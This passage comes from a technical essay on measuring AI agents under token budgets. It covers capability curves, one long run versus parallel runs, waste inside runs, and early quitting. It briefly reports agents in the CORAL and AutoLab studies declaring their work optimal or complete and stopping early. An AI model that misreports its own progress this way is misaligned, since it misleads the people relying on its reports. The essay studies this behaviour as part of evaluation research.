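| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both seem to gain little from larger budgets, but the TerminalBench budget rose by only 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. TerminalBench's gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still above the plateau threshold at 10 million tokens. The starting budget was also generous, since it corresponds to the longest published time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

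AISI's own summary of this research sounds more dramatic because of the choice of starting point. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and that going up to 5 million raised it by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. These are presumably relative increases, not percentage points, because the much larger step from 64,000 tokens added only 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

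The FrontierMath result is the least certain. The test has only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Some of the public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without.

The Last Ones, one of the study's two sets of hacking exercises, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. Scores had leveled off for the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 was probably scoring near the minimum the exercise can measure, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. The plateau test classifies both models the same way, so readers need to know how high a model scored as well as whether its score was still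 rising.

### When the protocol flattens the curve

A flat curve can mean that extra compute doesn't help, or that the model never used it. On HealthBench, the repetition guard ended every run without feedback, so the right-hand part of the curve is flat because no model was still running. The result shows that models settled on an answer early under this protocol, but not what they could do with 10 million tokens of useful work on a medical question. McFadyen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak gains, including missing medical knowledge, limits of the grading model, and an unsuitable scaffold.

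On TerminalBench, 34% of the runs without feedback used their whole budget, compared with less than 8% on each of the other four benchmarks. This is consistent with TerminalBench being the only benchmark where every model was still improving.

A small change to the scaffold sometimes removes the ceiling. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested web-search agents with a limit on calls to each of two tools. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3% with a limit of 10 calls per tool, 10.5% with 30 and 12.6% with 100. But it made only 14.2 searches on average when allowed 100, barely more than the 13.8 when allowed 30. It stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

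Liu and colleagues then gave the agent advice on using its budget and showed it after every call how much it had used and how much was left. With a limit of 10, its score rose to 12.8%, about what it had previously reached with 100. With a limit of 100, it rose to 14.6%. The differences are small and come from three runs, but the same tracker also improved scores for two other models and on two other benchmarks. An evaluator who had seen only the original curve might have concluded that the model couldn't benefit from more searching.

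It is also a mistake to blame the budget for every failure. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable tools. In 48 of 60 runs, the result was clearly worse than the model's own direct answers. The limit had stopped many of these runs, so the researchers repeated those without it. Some improved substantially, but 47 of the 60 results were still clearly worse. Repeating only the interrupted runs takes fairly little compute and helps show whether a limit is responsible for a low score.

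### Reach, reliability and efficiency

When a newer model has a higher curve, it may be solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more consistently, or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two independent runs. Requiring two successes reduces the effect of luck.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
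- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

Models with the same average score can differ greatly in how many tasks they can solve and how reliably they solve them. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, and an old model solves eight of them half the time, for a score of 20%. One successor solves the same eight tasks every time, and another solves sixteen tasks half the time, so both score 40%. A company that wants dependable help with familiar work would prefer the first successor, while someone worried about new dangerous abilities should pay more attention to the second.

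For each benchmark, the researchers regressed each measure on model release date and task difficulty. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
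| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach improved mostly on the harder tasks. SWE-Bench Pro left little room for such gains because all six models could already solve 71 of its 100 tasks.

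In the efficiency figures, a newer model's average includes harder tasks that older models never solved, and these may take more tokens. So the researchers repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. The savings remained on the four benchmarks that had originally shown them, although they shrank from 75% to 60% on the hacking exercises. FrontierMath had only four problems that every model could solve, too few to analyze.

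Despite these average gains, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens that agents need for a task with the time a skilled human would take. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks, and for each task AISI used the cheapest successful run by any agent. The relationship is a power law:

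tokens needed ≈ *a* × (human time)ᵇ

The exponent *b* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If a one-hour task takes at least 1 million tokens, a 40-hour task takes at least 13 to 40 million. A budget of 10 million is then ten times what the model needs for the one-hour task, but too small for the 40-hour task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the resulting failures look like a lack of ability. On The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

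AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. The fitted exponents imply that going from an hour to a 40-hour week should multiply token use by 13 to 40, while the rule implies a factor of a thousand, so the rule is at best a loose guide. The fit also must exclude tasks that no agent solved. If some long tasks went unsolved because they needed more tokens than the budget allowed, the true exponent may be higher.

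*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used 50 problems from a website that publishes how quickly people solve them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that machines' search time would grow much faster than humans' as problems got harder, which would mean an exponent above 1. The strongest models without an elaborate scaffold had exponents between 0.47 and 0.81.

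Holmes and Schmitt measured tokens per success, including the tokens used in failed attempts. Including these matters because the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. They fitted the exponent only to problems that a model solved at least half the time. Adding problems with lower success rates raised the exponent, from 0.64 to 0.75 for GPT-5.4, so tokens per success may grow faster for problems at the edge of a model's ability.

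The power law makes a rising curve harder to interpret. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects. Extra compute may improve the result on a given task, for example by letting the model find and fix a mistake. Or each task may need a certain number of tokens, so a larger budget lets the model complete longer tasks without improving its chances on shorter ones. A benchmark with tasks of many lengths would produce a rising curve either way. Plotting tasks of similar length separately would help distinguish the two effects.

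### Best submissions and known budgets

The curves of McFadyen and colleagues can never fall, because each run keeps its best score. In the five-run example, suppose run B finds the right answer at 1.5 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one at 6 million. The curve still rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 80% at 10 million. If the evaluator counts only each run's latest submission, the score is 60% at both budgets, because run D's success offsets run B's mistake.

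Unless the user can recognize a correct answer, the evaluator should also plot the score of the latest submission, or of whichever one the model chooses as its final answer.

Reading the results for every budget from the same runs creates another problem. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate robots, uses this method and notes that its curves show when the recorded runs succeeded, not how agents would perform if instructed to work within each budget. METR's note adds that the two measures are comparable only if each step of a run depends on what has already happened and not on what the agent expects to happen later.

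Computer scientists have long distinguished programs that can be stopped at any time from "contract algorithms", which are told in advance exactly how long they have. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) explains that a contract algorithm may return a meaningless result if it is stopped early. An agent that knows it has ten hours may do the same. Its performance curve would then understate what small budgets can achieve and exaggerate the benefit of large ones.

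Agents can learn to plan this way. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents trained with information about their budget generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, especially on hard tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, kept the budget secret. This avoids the problem, but the curve then describes an agent that can't plan for its deadline. METR writes in its note that agents should ideally know both their budget and how they will be scored, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much difference this makes in practice.

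An evaluator can measure the difference on a few tasks by starting separate runs with stated budgets of 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 million tokens. Together, the runs use at most 18.75 million tokens, less than twice the longest run's budget.

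## Testing one long attempt against several short ones

A rising capability curve shows that a model did better with 10 million tokens than with 1 million, but not that one long run was the best use of the 10 million. Someone could instead spend the same tokens on ten separate runs of 1 million and keep the best result. If the ten short runs do as well, the model gained nothing from building on its earlier work, which is the main reason to let it run for so long.

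The evaluator fixes a total budget of *B* tokens. **Serial allocation** gives all of it to one run, and **parallel allocation** divides it equally among *k* independent runs. The usual measure is **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds. The evaluator compares pass@1 for a run of *B* tokens with pass@k for *k* runs of *B*/*k* tokens each.

### What ten attempts are worth

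Suppose a short run solves 20% of a benchmark's tasks on average. If each run has an independent 20% chance of solving each task, ten runs all fail a given task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so together they solve about 89% of the tasks on average. But if the model always solves the same 20% of tasks and never solves the others, ten runs still solve 20%.

| Chance of solving each task | One short run | Ten short runs |
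|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 89% |
| 40% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 50% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 20% |

Suppose that one long run with the same total budget solves 45%. That is about half of what the short runs solve on the top row's benchmark and more than twice what they solve on the bottom row's. So the average score of a short run is not enough to judge a long one. The evaluator has to run each task several times, compute pass@k for that task, and only then average over tasks. Putting the average success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives the top row's 89%, which is the most that ten runs could achieve at that average rate.

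Results on real benchmarks can fall far short of that maximum. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model for competitive programming and tested it on 456 contest problems. One version solved about 38% of them in a single attempt and about 73% within 256 attempts. If every problem had had a 38% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved about 91%.

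Short runs can also all fail because they are too short. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the tokens needed for a given task vary little between runs, so if one run stops too early, the others probably do too. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so if 100 million tokens were split across ten runs, all ten would probably fail. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a Gemini model used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the best possible plan. At that rate a 200-step plan takes 9,400 tokens, and ten runs of 5,000 tokens would all stop about halfway.

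On the other hand, short runs get more turns from the same number of tokens when the budget counts everything the model reads. In the earlier made-up example of a growing context, 3.3 million tokens cover 50 turns in one run. Split among ten runs, they cover 140 turns in total but only 14 per run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that one sequential run is the better use of a fixed number of generated tokens if every step has the same chance of success. But processing a long context takes disproportionately more computation, so parallel runs can often generate more tokens with the same amount of computation. Evaluators should therefore say whether they matched the long run and the short runs on generated tokens, all tokens, or cost.

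### Choosing an answer without a checker

Pass@k counts a set of k runs as a success if any of them succeeds, which assumes that the user has a way to recognize the right answer, such as a proof checker or a good test suite. Without one, a user with ten runs has to choose among ten answers.

Voting can work when answers are short and wrong answers differ from each other. If two of ten runs give the right answer, it wins when the other eight all give different wrong answers, but loses when three of them make the same mistake. Voting is also hard to apply to programs, because two correct programs can look completely different. McFadyen and colleagues used pass@k instead of a vote partly because no single voting rule would have suited all their benchmarks.

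A model can also judge the attempts. Zhang, Guo and colleagues generated eight solutions per problem and had the same model judge them. With one verdict per solution, the chosen solution was correct on about 43% of problems. With eight verdicts, this rose to 48%, but a perfect judge would have reached 54%. The remaining gap came mostly from the model's limited ability to recognize correct code. Each verdict takes roughly 10,000 tokens, so eight verdicts can use as many tokens as writing the solution and should count towards the token budget.

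The researchers got better results when the model used the verdicts to repair its solutions. In their serial method, the model read a criticism of its last solution and wrote a new one, for up to 16 rounds. At 160,000 tokens per problem, this solved about 49% of problems, compared with 45% for parallel attempts. The serial method leveled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Running 16 of these chains in parallel raised the result to 61%, at an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. The model's training had included this cycle of checking and repair, so other models may benefit less from it. *SPIRAL* (2026) similarly reports that sequential reasoning can stop improving while voting and aggregation, in which a model combines several attempts into a new one, continue to improve with larger budgets.

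*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) instructs its merging agent not to pick the best-sounding attempt or ignore an important point that only one attempt makes. When attempts contradict each other, the agent has to decide which is more accurate instead of hedging.

### Results for runs of up to 30 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues made the comparison using existing runs. For each model and task, they took up to ten runs, half with oracle feedback and half without, and checked which had succeeded within a tenth of the total budget. The table shows the averages over six models at the largest budget tested, and the total budget at which ten short runs began to outperform one long run.

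| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Gain in points | Ten runs pull ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | about 23,000 |

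On the top three benchmarks, models work with tools in an environment that keeps its state, and each attempt needs a lot of tokens to make progress. Splitting the budget helped only near the top of the budget range, and only slightly. The gain on FrontierMath was a third of one problem. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, models answer questions without tools, and splitting helped at smaller budgets.

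The two large gains probably overstate how much splitting helps at equal compute. The repetition guard ended nearly all unsolved single runs on these benchmarks long before they had used their budgets, while ten runs could together use about ten times as many tokens. It would be fairer to compare the two approaches when they have actually used the same number of tokens.

A further problem with HealthBench is that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. Compared with the grades from two stronger models, it overrated 17% of answers by more than 0.2 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and underrated about as many. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but they don't fully cancel in pass@10, because one overrated answer among the ten is enough for a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so grading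 errors explain almost none of the gain there.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. The published correlations imply that the newer model gained less in 13 of the 15 pairs of models on TerminalBench, but in only 10 of 15 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is weak evidence. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. This suggests that recent models have become better at using a long run, though FrontierMath's 12 problems are too few to show this reliably.

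### Results for much longer runs

Evidence from runs of 100 million tokens or more is less favorable to long runs. In *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated how repeated sampling (making many independent attempts) should perform on tasks that have a score but no pass mark. Suppose one side keeps the best of *a* attempts, the other keeps the best of *b*, and every attempt's score comes from the same distribution. The best of all *a* + *b* attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If it makes ten times as many attempts as the other side, that probability is 10/11.

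On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings in chess, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 points. The rating therefore forms a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. If an agent's rating rises more steeply than this line, continuing an attempt helps more than starting again, and if the rise is shallower, it helps less.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts at a 2022 programming contest about drawing rectangles on a grid. Each attempt lasted 24 hours and could use up to 100 million tokens. Both agents improved quickly for a few hours, but by the end of the day their scores were rising more slowly than they would have with repeated sampling. The top human contestants started slowly, but later in the two-week contest their scores were rising faster than the repeated-sampling rate.

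That was a single contest, but a later paper from the same group, *When Agents Slow Down*, also covers sessions of up to 100 million tokens. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in that later paper first improved faster than repeated sampling and then fell below it. Splitting a fixed budget among several shorter sessions could therefore beat one long session.

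Zhang, Ji and colleagues saw an extreme case in CORAL, an existing system in which several agents each keep one long conversation. The agents had a budget of a billion tokens to speed up a program for graphics chips, but their last improvement came at 231 million. They then repeatedly declared their work optimal, and used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions. Prompts to continue didn't help. Restarts didn't either, because CORAL resumed the conversation in which the agent had already decided to stop.

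To address this, the researchers built a scaffold that stores every candidate solution and its measured score but discards the conversation that produced them. An agent called the Advisor reads a fresh summary of this record and gives each of three Workers a specific experiment. Each Worker makes three tries before the Advisor plans again. Every try is a new session that contains only the task, the Worker's assignment, its best candidate so far and the feedback from its last try.

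They compared this design with CORAL and two other systems. One task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. After a billion tokens with GPT-5.5, the new design averaged 1,112 cycles over three runs, and the best of the other systems averaged 1,276. The new design needed 68 million tokens to match the result that took the other system 986 million. With Claude Opus 4.8 and one run per system, the new design reached 1,039 cycles and the best of the others reached 1,130. On four tasks from FrontierSWE, also with GPT-5.5, the new design was behind the best competitor at 175 million tokens but ahead by an average of 5 points at 700 million. These were single runs, because one long run can cost thousands of dollars.

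The researchers also varied the number of Workers on the cycles task while keeping the total budget fixed:

| Workers | Cycles after 250 million tokens | Cycles after 1 billion tokens | Hours for 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,151 | 1,109 | 98 |
| 3 | 1,149 | 1,112 | 39 |
| 7 | 1,488 | 1,113 | 18 |
| 15 | 1,325 | 1,107 | 15 |

With a quarter of the budget, seven or fifteen Workers did much worse than one. With the full budget, the number of Workers barely affected the result, but fifteen finished in less than a sixth of the time. The Advisor passed on what each Worker had found, so the Workers were not independent. The best number of Workers varied across the FrontierSWE tasks, with no clear pattern.

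### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that the studies tested runs of different lengths. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run of up to 30 million tokens with ten of up to 3 million. Dividing a billion tokens among ten runs would leave 100 million for each, over three times their longest run. On a hard task, a model may need millions of tokens to make progress, benefit from continuing for a while, and eventually do better by starting over. If newer models can keep making progress for longer, that would also explain why they gain less from splitting a small budget.

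The scaffolds also differed. The repetition guard ended runs that got stuck, whereas CORAL's agents could keep declaring themselves finished for hundreds of millions of tokens. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of agents that write programs and prove them correct, found that the best balance between more turns and more attempts depended on the total budget, and possibly on how the model had been trained.

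What a run carries forward may matter more than how long it lasts. In the programming-contest study, repairs that each started from the previous solution and one criticism beat independent attempts. *Stateless Language Agents* also carried solutions forward without the conversations that produced them, and beat systems that kept the conversations. Long runs may therefore do better if they keep earlier solutions but discard the conversations. However, Zhang, Ji and colleagues never tested their own design with the conversations kept, so their results don't show how much discarding them helped. EvoX, one of the competing systems, also used a new session for every candidate, and it did about as badly as CORAL on the cycles task.

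An evaluator can add a third arm to the comparison. With a budget of 100 million tokens per arm, the arms would be one run of 100 million, ten independent runs of 10 million, and ten sequential runs of 10 million, each starting in a new session from the best result so far. If the sequential runs beat the independent ones, building on earlier work helped. If they also beat the single long run, the model did better without its old conversation.

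## Telling useful work from waste inside a run

Comparing one long run with several short ones shows whether the long run was a good use of its budget, but not which parts of it contributed to the result. A run that took 100 million tokens to solve a task may have needed only 20 million of them. An evaluator who knows which tokens were useful can set a better budget, find faults in the scaffold, and distinguish failed runs that were making progress from those that were stuck.

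### What counts as waste

A stretch of a run was **useful** if removing it would lower the chance or the quality of the result. If *R* tokens of the budget remained after the stretch, its usefulness is

(expected final score when continuing from its end with *R* tokens) − (expected final score when continuing from its start with *R* tokens)

If the difference is zero or negative, the stretch was waste.

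By this definition, a stretch can be useful even if it produces nothing. Suppose an agent spends two hours on a new sorting method, finds that it is slower, and restores the old code. The attempt was necessary if it ruled out a method the agent would otherwise have tried later. But if the next context summary leaves out the failure and the agent tries the method again, the first attempt was waste.

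Other waste is easier to recognize, such as when an agent repeatedly submits the same answer, drifts from the task, or keeps changing a solution that was already right. Early quitting wastes the budget the agent left unused, so there is no stretch of the run to remove. The evaluator instead has to ask whether continuing would have improved the result.

### From a log to a test

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, set agents 36 tasks that suit this kind of analysis. Each starts with a program or model that works but performs poorly, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A checker can score any saved version, so an evaluator can see when the run made progress. Here is a made-up run on such a task, with a budget of 10 million tokens:

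| Tokens used | Score | What the agent did since the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 40 | wrote a first improved version |
| 4 million | 60 | reorganized the data |
| 6 million | 60 | tried a parallel version, found it slower, restored the old code |
| 8 million | 75 | rewrote the inner loop |
| 10 million | 70 | made small changes, one of which slowed the program |

An evaluator can analyze it in five steps:

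1. **Mark checkpoints.** Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models on the AutoLab tasks and told them to save their work after every iteration and keep a journal. This costs few tokens, but the evaluator has to arrange it before the run.
2. **Score the saved states.** Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, did this for 6,199 saved versions from AutoLab runs, and 95% of them received a score. Each checkpoint costs one run of the checker and no model tokens. Small differences between scores may be noise.
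3. **Label the stretches** as progress, dead end, repetition or drift. This takes hours of a person's time, or tokens if another model does it.
4. **Cut the run short on paper.** The scores already show that stopping at 8 million tokens would have given a better result and saved a fifth of the budget. This step costs nothing more.
5. **Resume from checkpoints.** Nothing in the table shows whether the failed parallel version was a useful dead end. To find out, the evaluator restarts the agent from the 4 million and 6 million checkpoints, gives it 4 million tokens each time, and compares the final scores.

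The last step takes by far the most compute. Five continuations from each checkpoint would use 40 million tokens, four times as many as the original run, and would reveal only a large difference. If the outcome is pass or fail and the true success rates are 60% and 40%, the evaluator needs about 95 continuations from each checkpoint, or 760 million tokens, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Resuming therefore makes sense for a few important stretches, or for a question that the evaluator can test across many tasks at once.

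Labels from another model need checking for both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a model labels 30% of stretches as repetition. A person rereads 50 of those and agrees with 45, then rereads 50 of the others and finds 10 that are also repetition. The corrected estimate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%, or 41%. Checking only the stretches labeled as repetition would have lowered the estimate to 27%, which is further from 41% than the original 30%.

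Li and colleagues made a one-sided check of this sort when they counted the solutions that were new ideas. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 252 solutions into eight categories, and people reviewed every solution it had labeled novel and kept the label for three. This review could catch solutions wrongly labeled novel, but not novel solutions that the model had put in another category. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by reading all 302 runs that scored zero and classifying the failures themselves. Evaluators with less time would probably do best to read a random sample without knowing how the runs ended, since a dead end looks more wasteful in a run that failed.

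### What the agent's memory is worth

Li and colleagues found a way to use checkpoints that takes less compute. They stopped a run near the middle and had two copies of the agent continue from the same solution. One copy kept everything it had learned, while the other started without the conversation, the notes or even the comments in the code. The researchers compared only the next version that each copy saved, because a fresh agent given more time might rediscover what it had lost.

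Comparing copies of an agent with and without its memory isolates the value of dead ends, which leave a trace in the memory but not in the solution. On 32 tasks, the copies with memory did better for six of the seven models, with gains ranging from 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.15 for LongCat-2.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seventh, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 0.01 lower with memory on average, mainly because a few of its copies with memory saved unfinished work that scored zero. Judging an agent only by the next version it saves can therefore penalize one that is halfway through a larger change.

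Memory helped on average, but in a smaller number of cases it did harm because the agent carried forward a wrong conclusion or stayed with an approach that could not improve much further. Zhang, Ji and colleagues' scaffold succeeded without its old conversations, but this doesn't contradict the average benefit. The scaffold still had a record of past results, while Li and colleagues erased the notes too.

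Memory can do harm by showing a model its own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects an error has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without one, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy. In practice, accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15.

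To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history the model saw so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate when a long history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training by trial and error made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helped.

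The test used addition, which is very different from writing a compiler, and gave no credit for correcting a mistake. Since agents in long runs now usually reason before they act, this effect may matter less than wrong conclusions in their notes and summaries. An evaluator who suspects either problem can resume the run from a checkpoint with the errors removed and see whether the agent recovers.

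### Repeated answers and lost ones

Repetition is the most visible form of waste. McFadyen and colleagues report that 92% to 100% of unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. That range matches their figures for runs without feedback, but those figures also include solved runs, because a correct answer ended a run only if the model got feedback. The last column below counts only unsolved runs, using their figures for runs with oracle feedback.

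| Benchmark | All runs without feedback that ended in repetition | Unsolved runs with oracle feedback that ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 100% | over 99% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98% | 92% |
| FrontierMath | 94% | 86% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92% | 99% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 61% |

Runs thus usually ended in repetition, with or without feedback, but these figures don't show how the runs used their tokens. The repetition guard stopped a run after three equivalent submissions, so the repeated part may have been short. Giving the same answer three times is reasonable without feedback if the answer is right, but harder to defend when feedback has already marked it wrong. Letting a sample of runs continue past the guard would show how many produce a different answer.

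Losing a good answer, as models did on HealthBench, can be worse than repeating one. Li and colleagues measured similar losses on AutoLab by dividing each run's final score by its best score. Six of the seven models kept 93% to 99% of their best score on average, but DeepSeek V4 Pro kept only 80%.

A scaffold can prevent most of this by saving the best version, provided that a checker can identify it. Prevention is harder when the model has to judge the versions itself. In one run that Xu and colleagues describe, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a faster program than the one it submitted, but discarded it because it wrongly judged that the program broke the rules.

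### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can make even a single answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this effect. A typical question said that you have an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. The correct answer was always two.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning by asking for more or less of it and, separately, by letting the model answer each question five times and ranking the answers by length. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew, with both methods. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it showed no such drop when the researchers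 asked for longer reasoning.

The result for Opus 4 is good evidence that extra reasoning did harm, because the researchers controlled the length. R1's result may instead have arisen because models write more when they are already confused. Length would then be a symptom of failure, not its cause. The same problem affects any log in which failed runs are longer than successful ones.

Stopping a model's reasoning early directly tests whether the length of the reasoning affects the result. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) did this with questions about what other people know or believe, making the model answer after a fixed number of tokens. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.706, better than with unlimited reasoning or none. The best limit differed between models, and for one model it was 2,000 tokens on one benchmark and 1,000 on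 another. A fixed limit chosen on one set of tasks may therefore hurt performance on another.

These effects don't appear in every case. Gema and colleagues found that models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their experiments tested models from 2025 on single answers, not on runs that last days.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose measuring effort by how late a model's predictions settle, rather than by length. A model computes each token in a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction after every layer. The prediction often settles early for a word like "and", but it may keep changing until near the end for the number after an equals sign. The measure is the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in roughly the last 15% of layers.

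Across eight model settings and four benchmarks, this share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with −0.59 for length. The researchers sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, which hides most of the variation between individual responses and makes the relationship look stronger than it is. In two of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark the correlation was negative, and a simpler measure of the model's confidence averaged 0.61. The method also requires access to the model's internal layers, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models. Even where the method works, it measures the model's effort, including effort put into bad ideas.

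### Agents that quit early

Long runs also fail because the agent stops too soon. Xu and colleagues tested 17 models on AutoLab and concluded that persistence in measuring, editing and retrying was the best predictor of success, ahead of the quality of the first attempt. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 rounds of changes in 40 minutes and cut a program's running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after exploring very little.

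This is a correlation, so persistence may not have caused the success. A capable agent may keep going because it keeps finding improvements. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came second overall with a median of 12 steps per run, compared with 57 for Opus 4.6. Some agents used all their time without persisting usefully. On the GPU tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent so long reasoning between actions that it took fewer than ten in 9 of its 12 runs before time ran out.

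Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence from 665 AutoLab runs, apparently from the same set that Li and colleagues used, and 1,517 FrontierSWE runs. On AutoLab, the agent chose to stop in 66% of runs, typically after about a third of the time allowed. In 87% of those cases, the agent claimed in its last message that the work was complete.

To estimate how much the agents lost by stopping, the researchers looked at other runs by the same model on the same task that had nearly the same score at that point but kept working. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The comparison is imperfect because the agents that continued may have had ideas the others lacked. A direct test would make the stopped agents continue, which neither benchmark did.

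Early quitting also changes the shape of a capability curve. On AutoLab, about 28% of the flattening over time came from agents quitting, and the rest from slower progress by those still working. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranked sixth and seventh of seven by improvement per unit of time allowed, but first and second per unit of time they actually worked. The second measure favors agents that quit early, because early progress is usually the fastest, but the two models still ranked first and third in a comparison of all seven over the same early period. Reporting the share of the budget each model used would help readers distinguish early quitting from slow progress.

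### When to stop a run

If agents are poor judges of when to stop, the scaffold can apply a stopping rule instead. The obvious rule is to stop or restart a run that has gone a long time without improving. Zheng and colleagues tested such rules on recorded runs. They cut each run off where a rule would have stopped it and used other recorded runs as the restarts.

Restarting an agent whenever it quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, because it used the time the agent had left. Restarting the agent both when it quit and when it had gone a fifth of the budget without improvement lowered scores by 4.6 and 11.5 points, compared with restarting only when it quit.

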